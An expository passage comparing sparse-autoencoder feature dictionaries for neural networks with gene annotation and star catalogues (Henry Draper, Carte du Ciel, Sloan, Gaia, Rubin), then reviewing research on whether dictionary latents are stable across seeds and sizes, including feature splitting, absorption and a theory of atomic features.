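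Catalogues also help doctors find the genes behind rare diseases. In 2009 Sarah Ng and colleagues read the protein-coding DNA of four people with Miller syndrome, which causes malformations of the face and limbs. Every person has thousands of variants, but the researchers discarded those already listed in public databases. Only one gene had two unlisted variants in all four patients, so they could identify it without a theory of how the syndrome develops. For common diseases, the ENCODE consortium found that variants associated with disease occur in its mapped elements more often than chance would predict. It also reported that most of these variants lie "in or near" such elements, but this is weaker evidence because 99 per cent of the genome lies within 1,700 letters of one.

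Some predictions work without a known mechanism. The consortium could predict most of the variation in how much RNA cells make from different genes, using only the proteins and chemical marks near the start of each gene. It stressed that several different causal mechanisms would fit the same correlations. Geneticists predict people's traits in a similar way, with a weighted sum:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

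Here xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of variant i that a person has, and βᵢ is the average difference associated with each copy. If each copy of one variant is associated with 0.3 cm more height and each copy of another with 0.2 cm less, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second gets a score of 0.4 cm. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported that about 12,000 variants accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but nobody knows what most of these variants do.

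This supports the careful version of Anderson's argument, but the same variants accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in other populations. Many of them probably don't affect height but tend to occur together with variants that do, and these associations differ between populations. A latent that predicts lying in one kind of conversation could fail in another for a similar reason.

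### How far the comparison reaches

Most labels in feature dictionaries are like GO's electronic annotations, in that a program wrote them and nobody reviewed them individually. Dictionary makers could adopt evidence codes too. One code might mark labels that a language model inferred from the passages that activate a latent most strongly, another those that also predicted activity on new text, and a third those that researchers confirmed by changing the latent. Gene labels tend to be too specific, and feature labels may have the same problem. If the passages that most strongly activate a latent for French all happen to be contracts, a language model will probably label it "French legal text".

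Feature labels also raise a problem much like the one ENCODE had with the word "functional". Researchers may measure that a latent is active on passages about deception, but calling it a "deception latent" suggests that the model uses it to deceive. Showing that requires intervening on the latent.

Errors spread less directly in feature dictionaries than in gene databases. A language model usually labels each latent from the passages that activate it, not by copying the label of a similar latent, so one mistake doesn't automatically produce another. Mistakes spread when people rely on the labels, for example to choose latents for a circuit diagram that others then reuse. Neuronpedia can replace a bad label on its website, but not in the papers that quoted it. Researchers now also train SAEs on Evo 2, a model of DNA, and compare the latents with existing gene annotations, so errors in those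 annotations could enter feature dictionaries directly.

Biologists know that an unexplained gene in the minimal cell does something, because the cell dies or grows poorly without it, but an unexplained latent may do nothing in the network. Biologists can also infer a gene's function from related genes, because those genes descend from a common ancestor. Latents in separately trained models have no common ancestor, so similarity between them is weaker evidence that they do the same job.

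The most important difference between annotating a genome and cataloguing a network's features is what the labels are attached to. Two laboratories that sequence the same DNA will get the same letters, apart from occasional errors, so they can agree on which stretch they mean even if they disagree about what it does. A network's weights are also a definite string, but the entries in a feature dictionary are not pieces of that string. They depend on how the dictionary's makers trained it, so two teams that start from the same network may disagree about what there is to label.

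## What the history of sky surveys shows

Astronomers rarely disagree about what there is to label, because a star is the same star in every observatory's list. But some catalogues contributed far more to theory than others, and the differences between them suggest what a catalogue needs besides well-defined entries.

### The Henry Draper Catalogue

In 1886 Anna Palmer Draper began paying Harvard College Observatory to photograph the spectra of stars, in memory of her husband Henry, a pioneer of the technique. A star's spectrum is its light spread out by colour, with dark lines at the wavelengths that atoms in the star's outer layers absorb. The observatory's director, Edward Pickering, placed a prism in front of the telescope so that one photographic plate recorded many spectra at once, and he hired women to read the plates.

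Williamina Fleming sorted the first 10,000 stars into lettered classes, mainly by the strength of their hydrogen lines, with A for the strongest. Annie Jump Cannon later dropped most of the letters and put the rest in the order O, B, A, F, G, K, M, so that all the lines changed gradually from each class to the next. She also divided the classes into tenths, so a star halfway between A and F is an A5. The Henry Draper Catalogue, which Harvard published between 1918 and 1924, gives her classes for 225,300 stars. Cannon had no theory of why the lines changed, although astronomers suspected temperature because the stars' colours run from blue to red in the same order.

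The classes became much more informative when astronomers combined them with distances. How bright a star looks (F) depends on how much light it gives off (its luminosity, L) and how far away it is (d):

F = L / 4πd²

If two stars look equally bright and one is ten times as far away, it gives off 100 times as much light. Astronomers can measure a nearby star's distance from its parallax, the small shift in its position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Ejnar Hertzsprung in Europe and Henry Norris Russell at Princeton independently compared luminosity with class, and in 1913 Russell presented a diagram of the two, using Harvard's classes before the full catalogue was in print. Most stars lay along a diagonal band from luminous blue ones to dim red ones, but some red stars were far too luminous for the band. Nobody could have found these two kinds of red star from a list of classes alone,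 because both kinds can belong to the same class. Betelgeuse and Lalande 21185 are both about class M2, but Betelgeuse gives off more than a million times as much visible light.

Another Harvard astronomer, Antonia Maury, had already noticed a sign of this difference. In the 1890s she used a "c" to mark stars whose spectra had unusually narrow lines, and Hertzsprung found that these stars were extremely luminous. He told Pickering that ignoring the mark was like classing whales with fish. Cannon's simpler scheme made it practical to classify a quarter of a million stars, but it largely left out Maury's distinction.

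The explanation of the classes came from physics. In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha published an equation for how many atoms in a hot gas have lost an electron. For hydrogen it is

N₊/N₀ = (kT/Pₑ) × (2πmkT/h²)^(3/2) × e^(−χ/kT)

Here N₊/N₀ is the ratio of ionised atoms (those that have lost an electron) to neutral ones, T is the temperature, Pₑ is the pressure of the free electrons, m is the mass of an electron, χ is the energy needed to remove an electron from the atom, and k and h are physical constants.

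Hydrogen's visible lines come from neutral atoms whose electron is at the second energy level. Heating the gas lifts more electrons to that level, but further heating removes them from their atoms. At an electron pressure of 20 pascals, a plausible value for a star's outer layers, about 5 hydrogen atoms in a billion can absorb these lines at 5,800 kelvin. The number rises to about 9,000 at 10,000 kelvin and falls to about 300 at 20,000 kelvin. The lines are therefore strongest near 10,000 kelvin, the temperature of an A star. A star with weak hydrogen lines can be either hotter or cooler than that, so Fleming's order had mixed hot stars with cool ones.

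In her 1925 thesis, Cecilia Payne measured the strength of many spectral lines in each class on Harvard's plates. She used Saha's theory, as improved by Ralph Fowler and Edward Milne, to assign temperatures to the classes, and showed that the stars differed mainly in temperature and much less in composition. She also found that hydrogen was vastly more common than the metals. Russell considered this impossible, and Payne wrote that the result was almost certainly not real. Four years later, Russell himself concluded that hydrogen was that abundant.

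Harvard's astronomers contributed the ordered classes and the plates on which Payne could see where each line was strongest. The energy levels came from atomic theory and laboratory measurements, the equation from thermodynamics, and the distances from parallax, and classifying another million stars would not have supplied any of them. Saha and Payne needed only a few well-measured spectra from each class to test the theory, not all 225,300 stars. The full catalogue was more useful for other questions, such as how different kinds of star are distributed across the Milky Way.

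### The Carte du Ciel

In April 1887 more than fifty astronomers met in Paris and agreed to photograph the whole sky. About twenty observatories took part, each responsible for a strip. Short exposures were for the Astrographic Catalogue, a list of measured positions for stars down to the eleventh magnitude, about a hundred times fainter than the naked eye can see. Longer exposures were for the Carte du Ciel, a printed chart of still fainter stars. On many of the chart plates, observers made three exposures and moved the telescope slightly between them, so that each star appeared as a tiny triangle and could be distinguished from a speck of dust.

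The work took decades longer than the founders had planned. Staff measured the stars' positions by hand through microscopes, and when some observatories dropped out, others took over their strips of sky. The last part of the Astrographic Catalogue came out in 1964, 77 years after the meeting, and the catalogue lists about 4.6 million stars. The observatories never finished the chart, which was very expensive to print.

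Historians have argued that the Carte du Ciel project held back astrophysics in Europe, especially in France, by tying up telescopes, staff and money in routine measurements of star positions. American observatories, meanwhile, were free to study what stars are made of. The timing fits this argument, but the Americans also had rich donors and good mountain sites. Potsdam took on a strip of the sky for the project and still remained a centre of astrophysics, with Hertzsprung on its staff from 1909. The project was probably one of several causes of Europe's lag. Critics of feature dictionaries fear a similar drain on researchers' time.

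The old positions became valuable a century later. Between 1989 and 1993, the European Space Agency's Hipparcos satellite measured the positions of stars. The US Naval Observatory then recalculated the positions in the Astrographic Catalogue, using Hipparcos stars as reference points. In 2000 a team led by Erik Høg published Tycho-2, a catalogue of the motions of about 2.5 million stars. The team calculated these motions by comparing the satellite's positions with those in the Astrographic Catalogue and many other ground-based catalogues.

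A star's motion across the sky is its change of position divided by the time between two measurements. If the positions have errors σ₁ and σ₂, the error in the motion is

√(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (t₂ − t₁).

A typical position from the old plates dates from around 1907 and has an error of about 0.2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Combining it with a satellite position from 1991 that has an error of 0.06 arcseconds gives the star's motion over 84 years, with an error of √(0.2² + 0.06²)/84, or about 0.0025 arcseconds per year. Two satellite positions of the same quality, taken three years apart, would give an error of about 0.028 arcseconds per year, which is eleven times larger. The plates were useful because they recorded where stars were in 1907, which could no longer be observed in 1991.

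Researchers can train a new feature dictionary as long as the model's weights are kept, so dictionaries do not gain value with age as the old plates do. Dictionaries for intermediate versions of a model are closer to the plates, since developers may delete those versions.

### The Sloan survey and a predicted distance

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000 with a telescope in New Mexico, is the clearest example of a catalogue that came after the theory. Its astronomers photograph the sky in five colours and take spectra of selected objects. They use a galaxy's spectrum to measure its redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light, and calculate its distance from that.

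In 1970 Jim Peebles and Jer Yu in the United States, and Rashid Sunyaev and Yakov Zeldovich in the Soviet Union, studied sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe. Each dense spot in the gas sent out a wave in all directions. After about 380,000 years the gas had cooled enough for light to escape, and the waves stopped, each leaving a slightly denser shell around its starting point. Galaxies later formed a little more often at the centres and in the shells. The universe has expanded since then, so the shells should now have a radius of about 500 million light-years. Pairs of galaxies should therefore be slightly more common at that separation than at somewhat shorter or longer ones. Astronomers call this pattern baryon acoustic oscillations. They had already worked out the expected distance from measurements of the oldest light in the universe before the Sloan team looked for it.

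To test the prediction, astronomers count pairs of galaxies at each separation r and compare them with pairs in a set of random points. In its simplest form, the measure is

ξ(r) = DD(r)/RR(r) − 1,

where DD is the number of pairs of galaxies and RR is the number of pairs of random points, scaled to the same total. If there are 1,010 pairs of galaxies for every 1,000 random pairs, ξ is 0.01. The random points must have the same gaps and the same depth as the survey. If the telescope never looked at one part of the sky, for example, the random points must be absent there too, or the gap will look like a pattern among the galaxies.

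In 2005 Daniel Eisenstein and colleagues applied a refined version of this measure to 46,748 luminous red galaxies from the Sloan survey. They found the bump at the expected separation, where ξ is about 0.01. A signal this clear would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times. A team using a telescope in Australia reported a similar pattern the same year.

Scale mattered here because a small excess is hard to distinguish from chance without a large sample. If pairs were independent of one another, a team would need about 90,000 of them to detect an excess of 1 per cent at the usual threshold of three standard deviations. Theory also helped by telling the team which separation to examine. Someone who searches a million latents for any that seem to respond to lying has no such guidance, so most hits may be due to chance.

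### Galaxy Zoo and the agreement between labellers

The Sloan survey also produced far more images of galaxies than astronomers could sort. In 2007 a team that included Chris Lintott and Kevin Schawinski launched Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers looked at Sloan images and said whether each galaxy was a smooth ellipse or a spiral, and which way a spiral turned. More than 100,000 people took part, and together they classified each of nearly 900,000 galaxies about 40 times on average.

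Because several volunteers classified each galaxy, every label came with a measure of agreement. If 31 of 38 volunteers call a galaxy a spiral, for example, the agreement is 82 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Astronomers who needed a reliable sample could keep only galaxies on which at least 80 per cent of volunteers agreed, or 95 per cent for a stricter sample. The volunteers usually agreed with professionals on galaxies that both had classified.

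But labellers can agree and still be wrong. The volunteers reported more anticlockwise spirals than clockwise ones, though there is no physical reason to expect a preferred direction as seen from the Earth. The team then showed them mirror images of some galaxies. A real excess should have switched to clockwise, but the volunteers still saw too many anticlockwise spirals. The excess therefore came from the people or the website. Distance caused another bias, because the arms of a remote spiral blur together and the galaxy looks smooth. The team estimated how this bias changed with distance and corrected the votes.

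Makers of feature catalogues could copy this method by asking several different language models to label the same latent and publishing how closely the labels agree, although models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. They could also adapt the mirror test by changing the passages in a way that should change the label, such as translating French contracts into English, and checking whether the label changes.

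### Gaia and Rubin in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, ESA published the fourth data release of Gaia, a satellite that measured the positions, motions and brightness of stars. According to *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond* (Panyos, 2026), the release contains 1.5 trillion observations of 2.8 billion objects, about half of what Gaia gathered. The observations run from July 2014 to January 2020 (Lea, 2026, *Here's what 2.8 billion stars look like*), and the rest will not be released before the end of 2030. One early result is a list of 23 dormant black holes, which give off no light that would reveal them. Astronomers found them because their gravity makes companion stars wobble. Only three had been known from Gaia before. Here again, the theory, in this case of gravity, was ready before the data.

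According to ESA's *Gaia DR4 content*, a guide to what the release was expected to include, the main table has about two billion objects, chosen for good measurements of both position and brightness. Separate tables give the results for all 2.8 billion objects and flag possible problems. Other tables help users identify spurious signals and list 30,162 periods that the processing left out. Gaia's scientists also classify almost 1.8 billion objects, give the probability of each class, and publish the examples they used to train the classifier.

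Part of the release resembles a feature dictionary. A neural network called a self-organising map sorts unusual objects into 900 groups by the similarity of their spectra, without using classes that people chose in advance, and ESA lists a typical spectrum for each group. But unlike with a feature dictionary, a user who doubts a group can check its members' distances and motions, which come from other measurements.

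The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is at a much earlier stage. UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) announced the official start of its survey on 30 June. Over ten years the telescope will return to each point of the southern sky about 800 times, and it can produce up to seven million alerts a night about changes in the sky. Software sorts the alerts so that astronomers can follow up the interesting ones. The observatory plans to base its first full data release on the survey's first year, so the release cannot appear before the middle of 2027.

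Astronomers already use smaller preview releases. *A Deep Look at the Ultra-Faint Milky Way Satellite Virgo III* (2026) describes a very dim galaxy that had about 25 probable member stars in the discovery data. Rubin's deeper images raised the count to about 114 because they showed fainter stars that the earlier images had missed.

### Selection effects

A selection effect is a difference between the things in a catalogue and the things in the world that results from how people made the catalogue. Suppose a telescope can detect only stars above a certain apparent brightness. A star 100 times as luminous as another is visible ten times as far away, and therefore in a volume 1,000 times as large, so luminous stars are heavily overrepresented. This is why nearly all the stars visible to the naked eye are more luminous than the Sun, although most stars near the Sun are less luminous than it is.

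Astronomers correct for this by estimating a selection function, the probability that an object with given properties enters the catalogue. The GaiaUnlimited project published free tools for doing this with Gaia, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Suppose a star of some type has a 90 per cent chance of being in Gaia's catalogue and, if it is in the catalogue, a 30 per cent chance of having a measured speed towards or away from us. Its chance of being in a sample of stars with such speeds is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so each star of this type in the sample stands for about 3.7 real ones. The debris of a small galaxy that merged with the Milky Way long ago had seemed lopsided on the sky, and astronomers used a calculation of this kind to confirm that this was only a selection effect.

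Interruptions matter for the same reason. The Rubin telescope stopped observing on 15 November 2026 because of a fault in its camera's cooling system. It resumed on the night of 26 November, according to Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026). The survey missed any star that flared and faded in between, but astronomers know the dates of the gap and can allow for it.

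Sparse autoencoders have selection effects too. Because of the sparsity penalty λ, an SAE ignores a feature that adds too little to the activation, much as a telescope misses a star below its brightness limit. Rare features are also at a disadvantage. Suppose that a feature contributes a length a to the activation, at right angles to every other feature, and appears on a fraction p of tokens. Giving it a latent then reduces the loss per token by an average of

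p × (a² − λ).

If a² − λ is 1, representing a feature that appears on one token in ten lowers the average loss by 0.1, while representing one that appears on one token in a million lowers it by 0.000001. An SAE with a limited number of latents will therefore tend to use them for common features. This is only a first estimate, because real features overlap and training is imperfect. But it implies that a dictionary is likely to miss rare features, which may include the ones a safety inspector most wants to find.

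Astronomers often measure how many objects they miss by adding artificial stars to their images and checking how many their software finds. Interpretability researchers could similarly train a model on data in which an invented concept appears at a known frequency, then check whether a new dictionary contains a latent for it. This test would be less exact than the astronomical one, because researchers can't control how the model represents the concept.

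### What feature catalogues have and lack

The table compares the surveys on four things that helped astronomers draw conclusions from them.

| Catalogue | Measured quantity besides the class | Theory that could use the data | Selection effects | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Draper | apparent brightness, with distances from other work | from 1920 | faint stars missing | none for each class |
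| Carte du Ciel | position and brightness | little use for the positions until a second set existed | brightness limit | errors in position, better known after recalculation |
| Sloan | redshift, brightness and colour | a prediction from 1970 | reproduced in the random points | yes |
| Gaia | distance, motion, brightness and spectrum | theories of gravity and of stars | estimated with public tools | for individual objects, with lists of known faults |
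| Feature dictionaries | direction, strength and frequency of firing | partial | mostly unknown | for whole dictionaries, and scores for some labels |

No single column separates the surveys that succeeded from those that failed. The Carte du Ciel had careful measurements but gave astronomers little for decades, while Harvard's classes proved useful even though Cannon devised them before there was a theory to explain them. Four surveys are also too few to establish a rule, especially when we already know how most of them turned out.

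Feature dictionaries are strong on measurement. Each latent has an exact direction, and researchers can count how often it fires and measure how the output changes when they raise or lower it. But the dictionaries lack an equivalent of the Hertzsprung-Russell diagram, in which a quantity measured independently of the label divides the entries into distinct groups. Researchers could look for one by plotting how often latents fire against how strongly they affect the output. If latents with similar labels formed separate groups, as red giants and red dwarfs do, theorists would have a definite pattern to explain. Firing frequency alone is a poor basis for such groups, because it depends partly on the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

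Feature dictionaries have less theory to draw on than catalogues of stellar spectra did. Saha could use hydrogen energy levels known from the laboratory, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's training data which latents a dictionary should contain. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training that might one day make such predictions possible.

Recording known errors is partly a matter of habit, and dictionary makers could get better at it quickly. ESA's *Gaia DR3 known issues* lists faults in the third data release, including some found after publication, and asks users to report others. ESA's *Gaia DR4 papers* includes a paper on how the bias in Gaia's parallaxes varies with a star's brightness, colour and position. A comparable record for a feature dictionary would show which kinds of latent tend to be mislabelled and in which direction.

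The most important difference is that stars exist whether or not anyone catalogues them, though a catalogue entry may not correspond to exactly one star. ESA warns that an object's identifier in the third Gaia release may not lead to the same object in the fourth, and that an entry in the new release may have no counterpart in the old one, or several. For example, a program may have mistaken two close stars for one. Astronomers can settle such a case by pointing a better telescope at the same place in the sky. Researchers can re-examine a network's activations, but to find out whether a latent is more than a product of one dictionary, they usually have to train another and see whether the latent comes back.

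## Whether dictionary entries are stable units, and how much they leave out

Several groups have tested whether dictionary entries are stable by training two or more dictionaries on the same network and counting the latents that appear in more than one. If most latents are products of a single training run, an inspector who relies on the catalogue instead of a theory has the wrong list, and a theorist who tries to explain the entries is studying SAEs rather than networks. Critics would also have a stronger case, because the catalogue would not even list the network's parts.

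A dictionary can have thousands of reliable entries and still lack one for the feature an inspector is looking for, so its completeness needs separate evidence.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers found a latent for base64, a code that writes any data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. All three labels may be correct, but the number of base64 features found depends on dictionary size.

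Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already encodes the general feature there. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L in a dictionary that also has a latent for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "starts with L" along d₁ and "lion" along d₂. Both features are present on the word "lion", so using a separate latent for each adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" latent points along d₁ + d₂ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of λ. The general latent then fires on "lake" and "lemon" but not on "lion".

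The label "words that start with L" doesn't mention the exception. Someone monitoring a general latent for questions about poisons could likewise miss questions about a poison common enough to have its own latent. David Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption in 2024, looked for it in hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to fix it.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

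An SAE starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with different seeds on an MLP sublayer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They paired the latents once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

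Only 42 per cent of the latents met this standard. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. A cosine of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space of 768 dimensions. Almost all random directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, and even the best match among 32,768 of them would normally have a cosine below 0.2, so the shared latents are not chance matches.

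Across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The latents seem to form a core that reappears almost every time and a large fringe that rarely does. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new dictionary, only about 1 per cent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. The most frequently firing latents tend to be in the core, though there are many exceptions.

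Some of the unmatched latents have good labels. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent fires. The closest latent in the other dictionary fires on fragments of words, mostly in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would see no sign that the first latent could exist.

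Agreement also depends on the SAE's design and training. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training. Older SAEs, which penalise the sum of the latents' values, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that over 90 per cent of latents matched in small GPT-2 dictionaries of the older kind.

A shared starting point can make dictionaries look more stable than they are. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so the seed may explain some of the agreement others have found between neighbouring layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes the gains of archetypal SAEs, a design meant to improve stability, to shared initial weights. It reports that its own method, which keeps the encoder and decoder aligned, makes dictionaries with different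 seeds more similar.

Unstable features may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a direction they learned for the 20 had about a one in four chance of reappearing with another seed. The SAEs found roughly the same plane each time but chose different directions within it. If this happens in real networks, some catalogue entries should describe a plane or a larger subspace, because the choice of any one direction within it is arbitrary.

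The usual checks of a dictionary's quality don't detect the problem. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Even the 5-million dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but by Paulo and Belrose's standard it shared only 2 per cent of its latents with the reference. The share was 17 per cent for 25 million activations and 29 per cent for 50 million. These figures are for one recent type of SAE, and an older type shared more, at 28 to 47 per cent. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

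Weak matches can be meaningless. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a latent for medical words, especially about cancer, was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three examples, the paired latents have the same number in both dictionaries. With more than 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. Dictionaries that start from different weights might therefore agree even less.

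### The search for canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries converge on a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided into smaller ones). They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope.

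The first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked if the reconstruction improves, but if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar. Where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's is only 0.29 higher. A test based on the angles between latents classified 657 of the 1,536 as new in this sense, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

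Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini was given a list of components like this and had to pick the matching latent from five options, it was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

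This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries have recognisable components, but weaker evidence that they consist of nothing else, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The rest of the "Einstein" direction may be specific to Einstein. The experiments covered only two models and no dictionary with millions of latents. Leask and colleagues claim that enlarging SAEs is unlikely to find canonical units, but they leave open whether such units exist. They advise researchers to choose whichever size suits the task.

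### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg of Cornell University published *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a reply that accepts most of these findings but interprets them differently. They assume that a network does have a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms, and work out what SAEs of different sizes should then find.

Their postulate is that every activation x has the form

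x = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M.

Here a₁ to a_M are the directions of the M atoms, each of length one, and zᵢ is the strength of atom i. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero at once. The directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K nonzero numbers. This condition rules out two descriptions of the same activation. If z and z′ both described x, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero numbers and A(z − z′) would be zero, so z and z′ would have to be equal.

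The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that also describes every activation exactly and meets the same kind of condition. It assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs and that their strengths vary freely. Then:

- No rival can manage with fewer than K active directions per activation.
- A rival with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.
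- A rival with exactly M directions, at most K of them active, is the same dictionary in a different order.

The assumption about strengths excludes compounds such as the "red circle" entry discussed earlier. If red and circle always have the same strength when they occur together, one direction can represent the pair. But if their strengths can vary independently, the direction of their sum varies too, and no finite set of compounds can cover every case.

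Real SAEs have too few latents to hold every atom, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Number the atoms from the most common to the rarest, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. For a dictionary with m latents, add up the probabilities of all the atoms after the first m:

T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + … + p_M

The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers atom i, with nearly the right direction and on nearly the right inputs, if

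pᵢ ≥ C × T(m).

The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M. Since T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, larger dictionaries recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that the SAE allows K active latents, that its error is within a fixed factor of the best possible, and that no atom appears only when another particular atom does.

The guarantee is modest. If the probability of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for a number of atoms proportional to √m. A dictionary 100 times larger is then guaranteed to recover about 10 times as many atoms, so the guarantee covers a smaller share of its entries than in the original dictionary. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

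The theory explains splitting and absorption with a separate theorem about hierarchies, in which one atom always accompanies another. Suppose a network has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with one latent available for them learns a general pet direction. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can represent pet, dog and cat separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules. On this account, a general latent that splits should return in a larger dictionary, whereas a reader of the earlier studies would expect latents to keep getting narrower.

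### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. Search engines use these lists to find texts with similar meanings. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

The team called a latent persistent if every larger dictionary contained a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73 per cent of latents were persistent for the Gemini model and 69 per cent for Nemotron. The team also trained a second version of three of the Gemini dictionaries, using a different seed.

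| Latents in the dictionary | Matched in the version with a different seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% (303 latents) |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% (2,974 latents) |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% (15,881 latents) |

The number of persistent latents grows with dictionary size, as the theory predicts. But agreement between seeds falls from 92 to 54 per cent, so the problem Paulo and Belrose found remains in large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues also used an easier standard, comparing only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required encoder directions to match as well.

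Persistent latents also tend to fire often, as the theory requires. If one picks a persistent and a non-persistent latent at random from one of the larger Gemini dictionaries, the persistent one fires more often in about 80 per cent of cases. But this could also be because a latent that fires often gets more training examples, so an SAE may learn its direction more reliably whether or not it is an atom.

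To test the prediction about training data, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents matched across pairs of collections. The team repeated the comparison with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Typically 1 per cent of those directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent. The SAEs clearly did better, but principal component analysis is a weak baseline because its directions depend heavily on the particular data.

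The test of hierarchies used the first letters of words, countries and continents, and the classification of species. On average, the dictionaries represented every level best at the two largest sizes. The general latent for words starting with "a" returned in a larger dictionary, as predicted. In the dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 latents it fired on only 24 per cent, because a latent for "ab" fired on most of the others instead. At 131,072 latents it fired on 95 per cent, and "ab" still had its own latent.

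This result is less clear than it looks, because Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the small ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from making the dictionary too sparse. If so, developers could reduce splitting by choosing a better number of active latents (K), but nobody knows the right number for a real network in advance.

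The theory also implies that different models might share atoms. The largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries have about 11,000 pairs of latents that fire on nearly the same texts, including pairs for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. These make up about 8 per cent of each dictionary.

The main limitation is that Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, whose output is the final product and is trained to reflect what a text is about. Most catalogues describe the layers of models that write text, where activations change from token to token and later layers use them in further computation. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test. Computer checks of their proofs make the mathematics fairly secure, so the doubt is about the postulate. The matches show that the activations have a stable structure, but not that a network uses the matched directions in its computations.

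The theory was published in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it. Ghosh and colleagues did study language models, and their results fit the idea that dictionaries slowly approach a common set of latents as training data increase. But they varied the amount of data at a fixed dictionary size, so they did not test the recovery principle.

### Conditions for an identifiable dictionary

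One can also ask for stability without assuming that atoms exist. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, would produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same active latents on each input, apart from order and sign. They regard this as a minimum requirement, because two runs that find different mechanisms cannot both be right.

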